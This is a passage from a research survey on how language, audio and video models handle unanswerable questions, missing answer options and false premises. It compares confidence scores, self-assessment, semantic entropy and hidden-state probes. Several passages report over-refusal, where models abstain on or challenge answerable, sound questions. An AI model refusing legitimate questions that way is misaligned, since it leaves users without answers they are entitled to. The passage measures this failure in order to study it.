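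| Audio Flamingo 3 | 77.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Most of these models did worst when only the correct option was absent. A model can detect from the text alone that "happy" is not an instrument, or that a recording won't reveal a dog's colour. To detect that "dog" is missing, it has to compare the recording with every option. Munot's decision models showed a similar difference. They chose a printed "none of the above" on 93% to 100% of lists of unrelated options, but on only 7% to 37% of lists where the options were articles of the European Convention on Human Rights and the case involved no violation of any of them.

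Audio Flamingo 3 rejected almost nothing in any of the three cases. On MMAU questions that the audio could not answer, it scored 9.8%, while its predecessor, Audio Flamingo 2, scored 99.1%. (A passage in the paper attributes the 99.1% to Audio Flamingo 3, but the full results list it under Audio Flamingo 2.) The newer model did score higher on answerable MMAU questions, with 79.3% against 66.4%.

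Kuan and Lee also told three models to reason step by step about whether the question was answerable before choosing. When the correct animal was missing from the options, Qwen2.5-Omni's score rose from 20.5% to 59.1% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 0.7% to 31.9%. Part of the gain may come from mentioning answerability rather than from the reasoning, since just adding an instruction to select "none of the above" if no listed answer was right improved every model they tested. They do not report whether the step-by-step prompt also made models reject correct options.

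In the video study, step-by-step prompting raised the share of lists on which Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%, but its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. Its replies grew from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000.

### Newer models on text questions

Kim and Jung, like Kuan and Lee, wanted to exclude questions that the model couldn't answer even with the correct option present, so they counted a mathematics question only if the model had answered it correctly in all three attempts. They deleted the correct option and explicitly told the models to abstain if nothing fitted. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. GPT-5-mini's rate was 12.8% in mathematics and 42.2% on a smaller set covering many subjects.

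Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time when told to abstain if no choice was correct, but 32.5% of the time when told to abstain if it was unsure. A model that has calculated an answer, such as 1.58198, has no reason to be unsure of it, so the second instruction doesn't clearly apply. Raising the stated penalty for a wrong choice from half a point to two points made hardly any difference.

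A model can also do well on ordinary multiple-choice questions by eliminating a few weak options. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, make elimination harder by pooling the options. They take five four-option questions about one long passage and put all 20 options in one list. The model must match an option to each question without using any option twice. To test abstention, they delete the correct answers to two questions and tell the model to write "none" for any question whose answer is missing.

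The false-answer rates of 11 models ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 99.8% for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on the remaining questions predicted these rates poorly. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had nearly the same accuracy, at 75.0% and 75.3%, but their false-answer rates were 28% and 70%. Eltahir and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the minimum, so the models might do better in normal use.

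*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* tests newer models at high reasoning effort. Its 194 questions come from research papers on the Arctic, and every list of options includes "I abstain from answering". Each model answers each question three times with the correct option present and three times with a wrong option in its place. The table shows five of the eight models, and its first column is estimated from the paper's overall accuracy figures.

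| Model | Chose the correct option when present | Abstained, correct option present | Abstained, correct option absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | about 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | about 57% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74.1% of the lists with no correct option, but it also abstained on 63.0% of the lists that had one. Across the eight models, the abstention rate was on average about 5 points higher when no option was correct, and only the increases for Astra and Fable 5.1 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

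The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this result, although a model can't detect that the correct answer is missing if it can't identify that answer. If ChatGPT 5.6 Sol had abstained whenever the correct option it would have chosen was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by up to 57 points instead of 2. Some of those correct choices were probably lucky guesses, and no Arctic scientist checked the questions, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the gap.

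### Is a printed "none of the above" a hint?

Most of these tests either include an option to abstain or state in the instructions that the model may abstain. Either cue could lead a model to check something it would otherwise ignore, and the test would then overstate how carefully the model checks without a cue.

When Wang and colleagues removed any printed option or instruction about missing answers, the video models pointed out the missing answer between 0% and 2.4% of the time. But the prompt also required them to reply with the letter of one of the given choices, so abstaining would have violated the prompt.

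Eltahir and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. Besides the pooled test, they gave the same questions one at a time in two formats. In one, they instructed the model to write "none" if the answer was missing. In the other, they printed "None of these answers is correct" as one of the options. Within each format, the list was equally long whether or not they had deleted the correct option, so the model could not use its length to tell whether that option was missing.

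| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers, instruction only | False answers, printed "none" | Over-refusal, pooled | Over-refusal, printed "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 12% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 17% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 30% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 57% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 98% | 46% | 0% | 19% |

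All 11 models had their lowest false-answer rates with the printed option. For Qwen3-8B, nearly all of the improvement came from printing the option, since an instruction alone barely helped. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, most of the improvement came from splitting up the pooled list.

The printed option also raised over-refusal in ten of the eleven models, compared with the pooled test. In every model, abstention rose more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, though the difference was small for Gemini 3.6 Flash (16 points against 13). If the option had only made models choose "none" more freely, abstention would have risen equally on both. The objection is therefore partly right, because a printed option does prompt models to abstain. But it also brings out some ability to tell the two kinds of question apart that they don't otherwise use.

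Other models choose a printed option of this kind too often or too rarely. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) adds "Cannot be determined" to questions that all have a correct option. One small model with extra preference training chose this option on 68% of the questions from MMLU, and its accuracy fell by 33 points. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 3.2% of the time when "None of the Above" was the correct choice. It usually picked a well-known name instead.

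### What the scores show about free-form answers

An assistant asked what animal is barking will probably say "a dog" when it doesn't have to choose from a list that omits dogs. Qwen2.5-Omni's 20.5% result therefore doesn't show that it would misname most of the animals in conversation. The result also doesn't measure how often the model would invent a word it couldn't hear, which requires free-form questions about speech.

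The question about the dog's colour is closer to ordinary use because the information really is missing, but a score on such questions could still be too high or too low as an estimate of free-form behaviour. The printed option shows that abstaining is allowed, while the list of colours gives the model wrong answers to choose from. None of these studies measures the size of both effects, so a multiple-choice score cannot be reliably converted into a free-form false-answer rate. Kuan and Lee chose multiple choice because it can be scored without a judge model, and they leave free-form answers to future work.

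The scores are more directly useful where software makes a model choose from a fixed list. In one of Munot's tests, decision models choose which tool an AI agent should use for a request. When none of the tools was suitable, Jev still gave its top choice an average probability of about 0.8. An agent that ran any tool scoring above 0.5 would often run an unsuitable one.

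## Why confidence in an answer does not show that the question has one

The usual way to make a language model abstain is to set a confidence threshold. The system computes a confidence score for each written answer and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the score falls below the threshold. An agent follows the same rule when it runs any tool that scores above 0.5 and otherwise holds back.

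A common score uses the probabilities that the model gives to its own words. The model writes one token at a time and gives each token a probability, based on the question and the tokens it has already written. For an answer of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

answer confidence = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*_L) / *L*.

Raising e to this power gives a number between 0 and 1. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 scores about 0.87.

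These probabilities are all conditional on the question, including anything false in it. A user of a Reddit forum for simple explanations once asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) includes this in a collection of questions from the forum, labelled for false presuppositions. The most popular reply explained that power plants don't store current, because the grid has to balance supply and demand. But people who ask how something is stored usually get a reply about storage, so a model may well assign a high probability to an answer about batteries. The confidence figures below are invented.

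| Question | Model's answer | Confidence | With a threshold of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | 0.98 | Answers correctly |
| Who composed *The Mission*? | James Horner | 0.35 | Abstains, avoiding an error |
| How exactly is current stored in power plants? | In large batteries | 0.90 | Gives a false answer |

Raising the threshold to 0.95 would block the answer about batteries, but also every correct answer that scored between 0.6 and 0.95.

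*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an extreme case, a language model that runs on the user's own device. On factual questions, its confidence was close to 100% almost regardless of whether it was right, so a confidence threshold would have had little effect. The model also made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises. The rate was 42.7 percentage points lower for Gemma and 56.4 points lower for Llama, which are similarly small models, so a failure rate this high is not inevitable in a model of that size.

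### Correct, wrong and unanswerable

A model can give a wrong answer to an answerable question, or it can answer an unanswerable one. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tests whether the same score can detect both errors. He sorts questions into three groups: answerable questions that the model gets right, answerable questions that it gets wrong, and unanswerable questions.

The questions came from SelfAware, the collection described earlier, which contains both unknowable and answerable questions. Wagner gave 150 of each kind to Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, and 120 of each to Qwen2.5 3B. He recorded two measures of output confidence, the average log-probability described above and the spread of the model's probabilities for the first token. He also recorded the model's hidden state (the thousands of numbers it computes internally) at the last token of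 the prompt, before it began to answer.

Wagner then trained small classifiers on each kind of data, one to predict whether an answer was correct and another to predict whether the question was answerable. A classifier that predicts a property from hidden states is called a probe. Training a classifier on output confidence too makes the comparison fairer than using raw confidence, although two numbers still contain much less information than a hidden state. The table gives the AUROC on questions not used for training.

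| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, correct or wrong | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Output confidence, answerable or not | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Hidden state, correct or wrong | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hidden state, answerable or not | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Llama's output confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one 84% of the time, but higher for an answerable question than for an unanswerable one only 67% of the time. The larger models did no better on answerability, and the largest did worst.

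The averages for Gemma show why. Both scores are in standard deviations, so 0 is the average.

| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability score from hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

On a graph with confidence on the horizontal axis and answerability on the vertical axis, correct answers are at the top right, wrong answers at the top left, and unanswerable questions almost directly below the wrong answers. Confidence therefore separates correct answers from the other two groups, but it is almost no help in telling whether a low-confidence question has an answer. That depends on answerability, which does not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

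The other models show the same pattern. Across all five, the confidence gap between correct and wrong answers was 0.82 to 1.03, while the gap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions was at most 0.32. That largest gap, in Qwen2.5 3B, would not help a confidence threshold reject unanswerable questions, because the model was more confident on them than on the answerable questions it got wrong. Wagner therefore proposes answering only when both scores are high.

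The vertical part of the L may have been a product of how the answerability probe was trained. Its training data labelled both correct and wrong answers "answerable", which might have forced the two groups together. Wagner retrained the probe without any wrong answers. It still placed wrong answers with correct ones, and separated the wrong answers from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

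The results on correctness are less certain because the models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, which left few correct answers to test on. The 95% interval for Gemma's 0.82 runs from 0.71 to 0.93.

### How much comes from the wording

An AUROC of 0.99 suggests that the hidden state records almost perfectly whether a question has an answer. Wagner checked this with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a question, not their order. It still reached 0.87 without access to any of the language models.

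The source of the questions explains most of this. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* took its unanswerable questions from Quora and similar sites, and its answerable ones from three existing tests of factual knowledge and reading. The researchers chose answerable questions close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the styles still differ. "What will the fastest form of transportation be in 2050?" doesn't look like a trivia question, so a probe can score well by detecting style alone.

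Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, object to the SelfAware dataset, which labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, however much the model knows about mountains. They argue that sorting such questions tests reading comprehension rather than a model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is a good objection to calling the result self-knowledge, but it matters less for detecting unanswerable questions, which depends in large part on reading the question correctly.

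The bag-of-words model identified most of the unanswerable questions from their wording alone, which makes the hidden-state scores less impressive. It also makes the confidence scores look worse, because the models' confidence in their answers barely reflected which questions were unanswerable.

### Asking the model directly

A model can also rate its own answer or predict beforehand whether it can give one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced both methods in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

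**P(True)** is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The model first answers the question. It then receives the question again with its proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True".

**P(IK)**, short for "I know", is the probability that the model can answer the question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict it. They sampled 30 answers to each question, so a question with 20 correct answers had a target of two-thirds. After training on trivia questions, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia, but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Wagner used a simpler version without training, which asked the model, "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

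On SelfAware, the P(IK) scores from this question separated answerable from unanswerable questions well for Gemma (AUROC 0.88) and Llama (0.81), but much less well for the three Qwen models (0.59 to 0.66). Gemma's average P(IK) was 0.77 on answerable questions and 0.24 on unanswerable ones. It answered only 28% of the answerable questions correctly, so its "yes" was a much better sign that a question had an answer than that Gemma would answer it correctly.

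P(True) ranged from 0.62 to 0.78. It is weak on false presuppositions because the model evaluates an answer that already accepts the presupposition. If the model didn't detect the false presupposition when it generated the answer about batteries, it may not detect it when it evaluates that answer.

### Questions that real users asked

CREPE is a harder test because its questions all come from the same Reddit forum. Yu and colleagues used the most popular reply to decide whether a question contained a false presupposition. Two people labelled each question, and a third settled disagreements. About 25% of the questions contained a false presupposition. Wagner tested his five models on 500 questions with false presuppositions and 500 ordinary ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs for detecting unanswerable questions or false presuppositions.

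| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Premise check | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Bag of words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, trained classifier | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference of means | – | 0.74–0.78 |

The bag-of-words classifier dropped to 0.59, so wording is a much weaker clue here. Output confidence was at or close to chance. The hidden state was still the best predictor, though its advantage was far smaller than on SelfAware. The last row uses a simpler probe, which averages the hidden states for each class and scores a new question by its position along the line between the two averages. It scored 0.78, which means it ranks the wrong question higher in more than a fifth of pairs.

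Some of the errors may be in the labels. One user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies, and the top reply was that boards meet only occasionally. It is debatable whether the question presupposes that board membership is a full-time job, and Yu and colleagues list it as ambiguous. Wagner also instructed the models to answer in a few words, which discourages corrections and may have made answers to the two kinds of question more alike.

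A probe trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE scored 0.65 to 0.70, well above the bag-of-words figure. The two datasets share little wording, so the hidden states probably contain some general information about answerability, but much less than the SelfAware scores suggest.

In the premise check, the model judges whether the question rests on a false premise. The check had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.67 for four of the models. Qwen2.5 3B scored 0.43, worse than guessing, because it accepted nearly every question as sound. Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better than guessing but accepted questions almost as readily. The average probability it gave that a question was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for questions with a false presupposition.

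### Why telling a model to check premises can backfire

Most users would add an instruction to the prompt rather than run a separate premise check. Wagner tested such an instruction on Llama 3.1 8B, using 120 questions with false presuppositions and 120 sound ones. Without it, the model never explicitly challenged a false presupposition. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model challenged 74% of the false presuppositions, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one reply, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

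The instruction made the model object more often, but the model still distinguished poorly between false presuppositions and sound questions. Its premise check had an AUROC of only 0.65. Because the scores for the two groups overlap so much, any change that produces many more correct challenges will also produce many more false ones. Qwen2.5 7B did not distinguish between the groups at all, challenging 76% of the false presuppositions and 78% of the sound questions.

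Unjustified challenges become a bigger problem when most questions are sound. If 25 of 100 questions have a false presupposition, as on the Reddit forum, Llama would at its current rates challenge about 19 of them, along with 43 of the 75 sound questions. Even a justified challenge may give the wrong correction. An automatic comparison with the human-written corrections confirmed only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false presuppositions, though it probably missed some correct ones that were worded differently.

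Larger models have the same problem. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, gave Gemini 3 Flash individual presuppositions from questions about cancer and asked whether each was true. It rejected 93% to 98% of the false ones but accepted only 13% to 33% of the true ones, depending on how much evidence it received and whether it reasoned first. With web search, it still accepted no more than 31% of the true ones. On simpler facts about people and places, search raised its acceptance of true presuppositions to 76%.

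They also estimated how this would affect ordinary use. Of 100 questions that they labelled from real chatbot conversations, about 13 had a false presupposition. They weighted each method's scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false presuppositions + 0.87 × score on other questions.

Answering the question without checking its premises performed best. But the formula gives equal weight to an unnecessary correction and a missed false presupposition, and a cancer patient might reasonably prefer several unnecessary corrections to one dangerous mistake. The paper also notes that false presuppositions may be more common in medical and legal questions.

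### Asking the same question several times

The methods so far use a single answer. Semantic entropy uses several, on the theory that a model that is making something up will make up something different each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If *p*(*c*) is the share of the probability that falls in group *c*, then

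semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*), summed over the groups.

The entropy of a set of sampled answers is zero when they all agree and rises as they spread out. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model answered a multiple-choice question five times, choosing D twice and A, B and C once each. These shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.92 bits. The correct answer was B, so the disagreement was a useful warning. The paper also reports that the model gave its first answer, D, a probability of almost 1. Samples drawn with the same settings would then hardly ever disagree, so the two measurements probably used different settings.

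Grouping answers by meaning makes entropy better at predicting wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of model and test, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for P(True). The extra sampling and comparisons take roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer, according to *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a summary by OATML, the Oxford research group behind the method.

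Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model repeats. For the dog that needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, if the model uses a different weight each time, its answers might be 30, 50, 75, 100 and 150 mg, and semantic entropy will be high. If it always uses 10 kg, every answer will be 50 mg and semantic entropy will be zero, even though the question still doesn't give the dog's weight. Likewise, a model that always produces the false answer that power plants store current in batteries will appear certain.

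Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, not consistent ones such as misconceptions learned from training data. In a University of Oxford (2024) announcement, Farquhar warned that "if an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy.

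Estimates of how often models repeat an error depend on what counts as repeating it. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) took only three samples and counted an error as repeated if at least two broadly matched. By that looser standard, 16% to 77% of errors were repeated, depending on the model and test. One model answered three times that Masahito Noto, a footballer, plays baseball. A model asked who composed *The Mission* gave three different wrong answers, including James Horner and The Doors.

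Disagreement between samples separated the varied errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but for the repeated errors the AUROC was only 0.34 to 0.55. Darshan and colleagues acknowledge that much of this difference follows from their definitions, because they used agreement both to sort the errors and to detect them. When they instead measured differences in the wording or meaning of the full replies, the difference in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29, but it appeared for all four models on all three tests.

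All of those questions had answers. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested questions that lacked a key fact. They made these by replacing a detail in each of 539 clear questions with something vague, such as "that region" for the name of a region. They then measured how well 16 confidence methods identified the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is ideal. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on the clear questions and 0.44 when the vague ones were mixed in, and the other 15 methods also got worse. The methods were still useful for finding errors overall, but they often rated answers to vague questions as more certain than wrong answers to clear ones.

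GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on none of the 539 vague questions. However, the prompt required a one-sentence answer and nothing else, so this result is weak evidence of how often GPT-4.1 would ask in an ordinary conversation.

### When confidence does work

Output confidence can detect some unanswerable questions well. Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions about invented countries and about well-known real ones, and its output confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.90. An unfamiliar name apparently lowered the model's confidence in its next words, whereas a question about power plants contains only familiar words. Wagner ran this test on one small model, and others may respond differently to invented names.

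Even for Gemma, this ability seems to depend on the name being invented. Wagner also tested Gemma on the capitals of real countries about which it had learned little, such as Comoros, and its output uncertainty identified these countries with an AUROC of only 0.55. These questions do have answers, but the result suggests that the AUROC of 0.90 does not reflect a general ability to detect when the model lacks an answer.

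A model's stated confidence can also work better than the probabilities it assigns to its words. Goloburda and colleagues showed each model its own answer and asked for the probability that it was correct. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 14B, this was the best of the 16 methods on the mixture of clear and vague questions. Qwen's score was 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the next best method. Yet Qwen2.5 14B had the lowest P(IK) score of Wagner's five models on SelfAware. Whether a model's self-assessment is useful therefore depends on the wording of the request and the kind of question, so a good result on one test doesn't justify relying on it elsewhere.

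## Inside the model: how a detected gap fails to stop the answer

Wagner found that a probe could usually detect from a model's hidden state whether a question had an answer, even when the model's confidence in its reply gave almost no clue. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues had reported a similar mismatch three years earlier in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023). They tested three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters on questions paired with passages. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions each require several facts. To make questions from the last two sets unanswerable, they replaced a needed paragraph with a similar one that lacked the answer.

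They then trained a probe on 800 questions from each set, using the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply. The table gives F1 scores for Flan-T5, the smallest of the three models, with unanswerable questions as the positive class. The last row is calculated from the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
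| Model's replies, ordinary prompt | 37.3 | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| Probe, ordinary prompt | 89.9 | 86.1 | 77.5 |
| Model's replies, prompt with a hint | 91.5 | 85.6 | 74.7 |
| Always abstaining | 66.7 | 81.6 | 57.4 |

The probe was far better than the model's replies at detecting unanswerable questions. On Natural Questions, though, it barely beat a program that always abstains, because 69% of the test questions were unanswerable. With the hint, an instruction on what to reply if a question had no answer, the replies did about as well as the probe. So the model could use the information in its replies, but rarely did so unless the prompt mentioned that a question might have no answer. The hint also lowered F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3% across the models and datasets.

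Abstentions were also common among the models' runner-up replies. Beam search generates text by keeping several candidate replies and outputting the most probable. When Slobodkin and colleagues gave Flan-UL2 credit for an abstention anywhere among three candidates, its F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 50.1 to 65.4.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so they also tested whether removing the information changed the replies. They altered Flan-UL2's hidden state as little as possible while ensuring no linear probe could read answerability from it. F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests the model had been using some of what they removed. The share of answerable questions with an exactly correct answer also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the removal affected more than abstention.

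### Steering with a single direction

*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* relies on the simpler kind of probe that did best on CREPE, the difference between two average hidden states:

*v* = average(unanswerable) − average(answerable).

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 2) for answerable ones. The direction *v* is (2, −1). A question's score is its position along this direction. The unanswerable average scores 2.2 and the answerable average scores 0. A new question at (2.5, 1) scores 1.8, so it looks unanswerable.

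The researchers calculated such a direction at every layer and at several token positions in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To choose among them, they added each one to the hidden state and measured how much this raised the probability that the model would begin its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The best directions came from layers near the middle of each model.

A conventional probe did slightly better than the directions on the dataset it was trained on. On the other datasets, however, its recall dropped by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the directions. The best threshold differed between datasets, so anyone applying a direction to new material would need some labelled examples to set the threshold.

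Adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore controls how readily a model abstains rather than helping it judge when to. Some of this control results from the method, which selected each direction for its ability to make the model produce the word "unanswerable".

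### The commit-abstain margin

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which parts of a model determine whether it answers or abstains. The study covers ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

Each layer of these models contains a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small neural network that processes the current position. Every head and MLP sublayer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for each token it could write next.

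Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "I" (as in "I don't know"), "Sorry", "Insufficient" and "Unknown". They count every other token as the beginning of an answer. The commit-abstain margin compares the highest score in each group:

Δ = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token.

If Δ is zero or more, the model prefers to answer. Since the final total is a sum, the margin also splits into a sum with one term for each component:

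Δ = *κ* + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*_K.

Here *κ* stands for the fixed terms, and *v*_k is how much more the output of component *k* adds to the answering token's score than to the abstaining token's. A positive *v*_k pushes the model towards answering, and a negative one pushes it towards abstaining. The calculation treats a rescaling step at the end of the model as constant.

The pushes below are invented, for a model that has to reply to the dog owner who left out the dog's weight.

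| Component | Push | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention head, layer 8 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| MLP sublayer, layer 12 | +2.0 | 4.0 |
| Attention head, layer 15 | +1.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention head, layer 24 | −1.2 | 3.8 |
| MLP sublayer, layer 26 | −2.3 | 1.5 |

The late components push towards "I need to know her weight", but the total is still 1.5, so the answering token is about 4.5 times as likely as the abstaining one. If the last push had been −4.0, the total would have been −0.2 and the abstaining token would have been more likely.

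The contributions added up in a similar way when Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. An MLP sublayer about two-thirds of the way through the model added 8.27 to the margin in favour of answering. Two later MLP sublayers subtracted 2.29 and 2.73, but the final margin was still 7.94 and the model answered "yes". The dataset labels the question unanswerable because it is an open research problem, although "yes" seems a reasonable reply.

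Nguyen and colleagues calculated the margin on SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and KUQ, the set of "known unknowns" that was the easiest part of *AbstentionBench*. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin that favoured answering.

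The opposite error was just as common. On average, the margin favoured abstaining on 29% of answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B had the lowest false-answer rate, 11%, but would have refused 45% of answerable questions. Gemma 3 4B answered 41% of the unanswerable questions and refused 25% of the answerable ones. A bias towards answering therefore explains only part of the problem. The margins for the two kinds of question overlapped, so moving the threshold would have reduced one error and increased the other.

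The pushes came in a similar order whether the model correctly abstained or gave a false answer. In both cases, their running total rose in favour of answering over about the first 80% of the layers. The total then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when it gave a false answer, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little or too late for the model to abstain.

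### Finding the components that matter

To find out which components affect the choice, Nguyen and colleagues multiply the output of each candidate by a gate, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They leave the model's own parameters alone and train only the gates:

1. They adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those gates, they continue training while pushing every gate towards 1. A gate that stays below 0.5 belongs to a component that makes the two kinds of question harder to separate.
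3. Starting again from the gates in step 1, they push every gate towards 0. A gate that stays above 0.5 belongs to a component that helps to separate them.

They call the components that stay off in step 2 "abstention-promoting" and those that stay on in step 3 "commitment-promoting". Together these form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLP sublayers and the rest were attention heads. The sum of the circuit's pushes had the same sign as the full margin on 88% of questions.

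Some of this sparsity comes from an earlier screening step, which left only 72 to 87 candidates in each model. The screening seems to have missed few components, because when Nguyen and colleagues doubled the number of candidates in three models, they found one more component in one model and none in the other two.

The two labels depend on whether a component's push is larger on answerable or on unanswerable questions. A component with either label can push in either direction. The first two examples below are invented, and the last comes from the paper.

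| Average push, answerable questions | Average push, unanswerable questions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.5 | Commitment-promoting |
| 0.0 | −1.5 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Abstention-promoting |

This rule labels a component commitment-promoting even if it pushes towards abstaining only when a question is unanswerable, which is what a good abstention mechanism should do. The paper's claim that commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier is therefore weaker support for a late correction than the running totals are. The difference in depth also varies between models. On average, abstention-promoting components came later than commitment-promoting ones by 14% of the model's depth in Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

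### Removing and amplifying components

When Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components, the models abstained less often, although the label might suggest they would abstain more. They switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. Llama 3.1 8B had abstained on about 63% of the questions and now answered nearly all of them. The AUROC of the margin fell by an average of 0.17, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of random components.

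Nguyen and colleagues call the direction of this change counterintuitive, but the labelling rule may explain it. If many of the "commitment-promoting" components push towards abstaining when information is missing, removing them would make a model answer more and make it worse at telling the questions apart. Removing the abstention-promoting group also produced more answering than abstaining (17.1% of questions against 7.8%), but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03.

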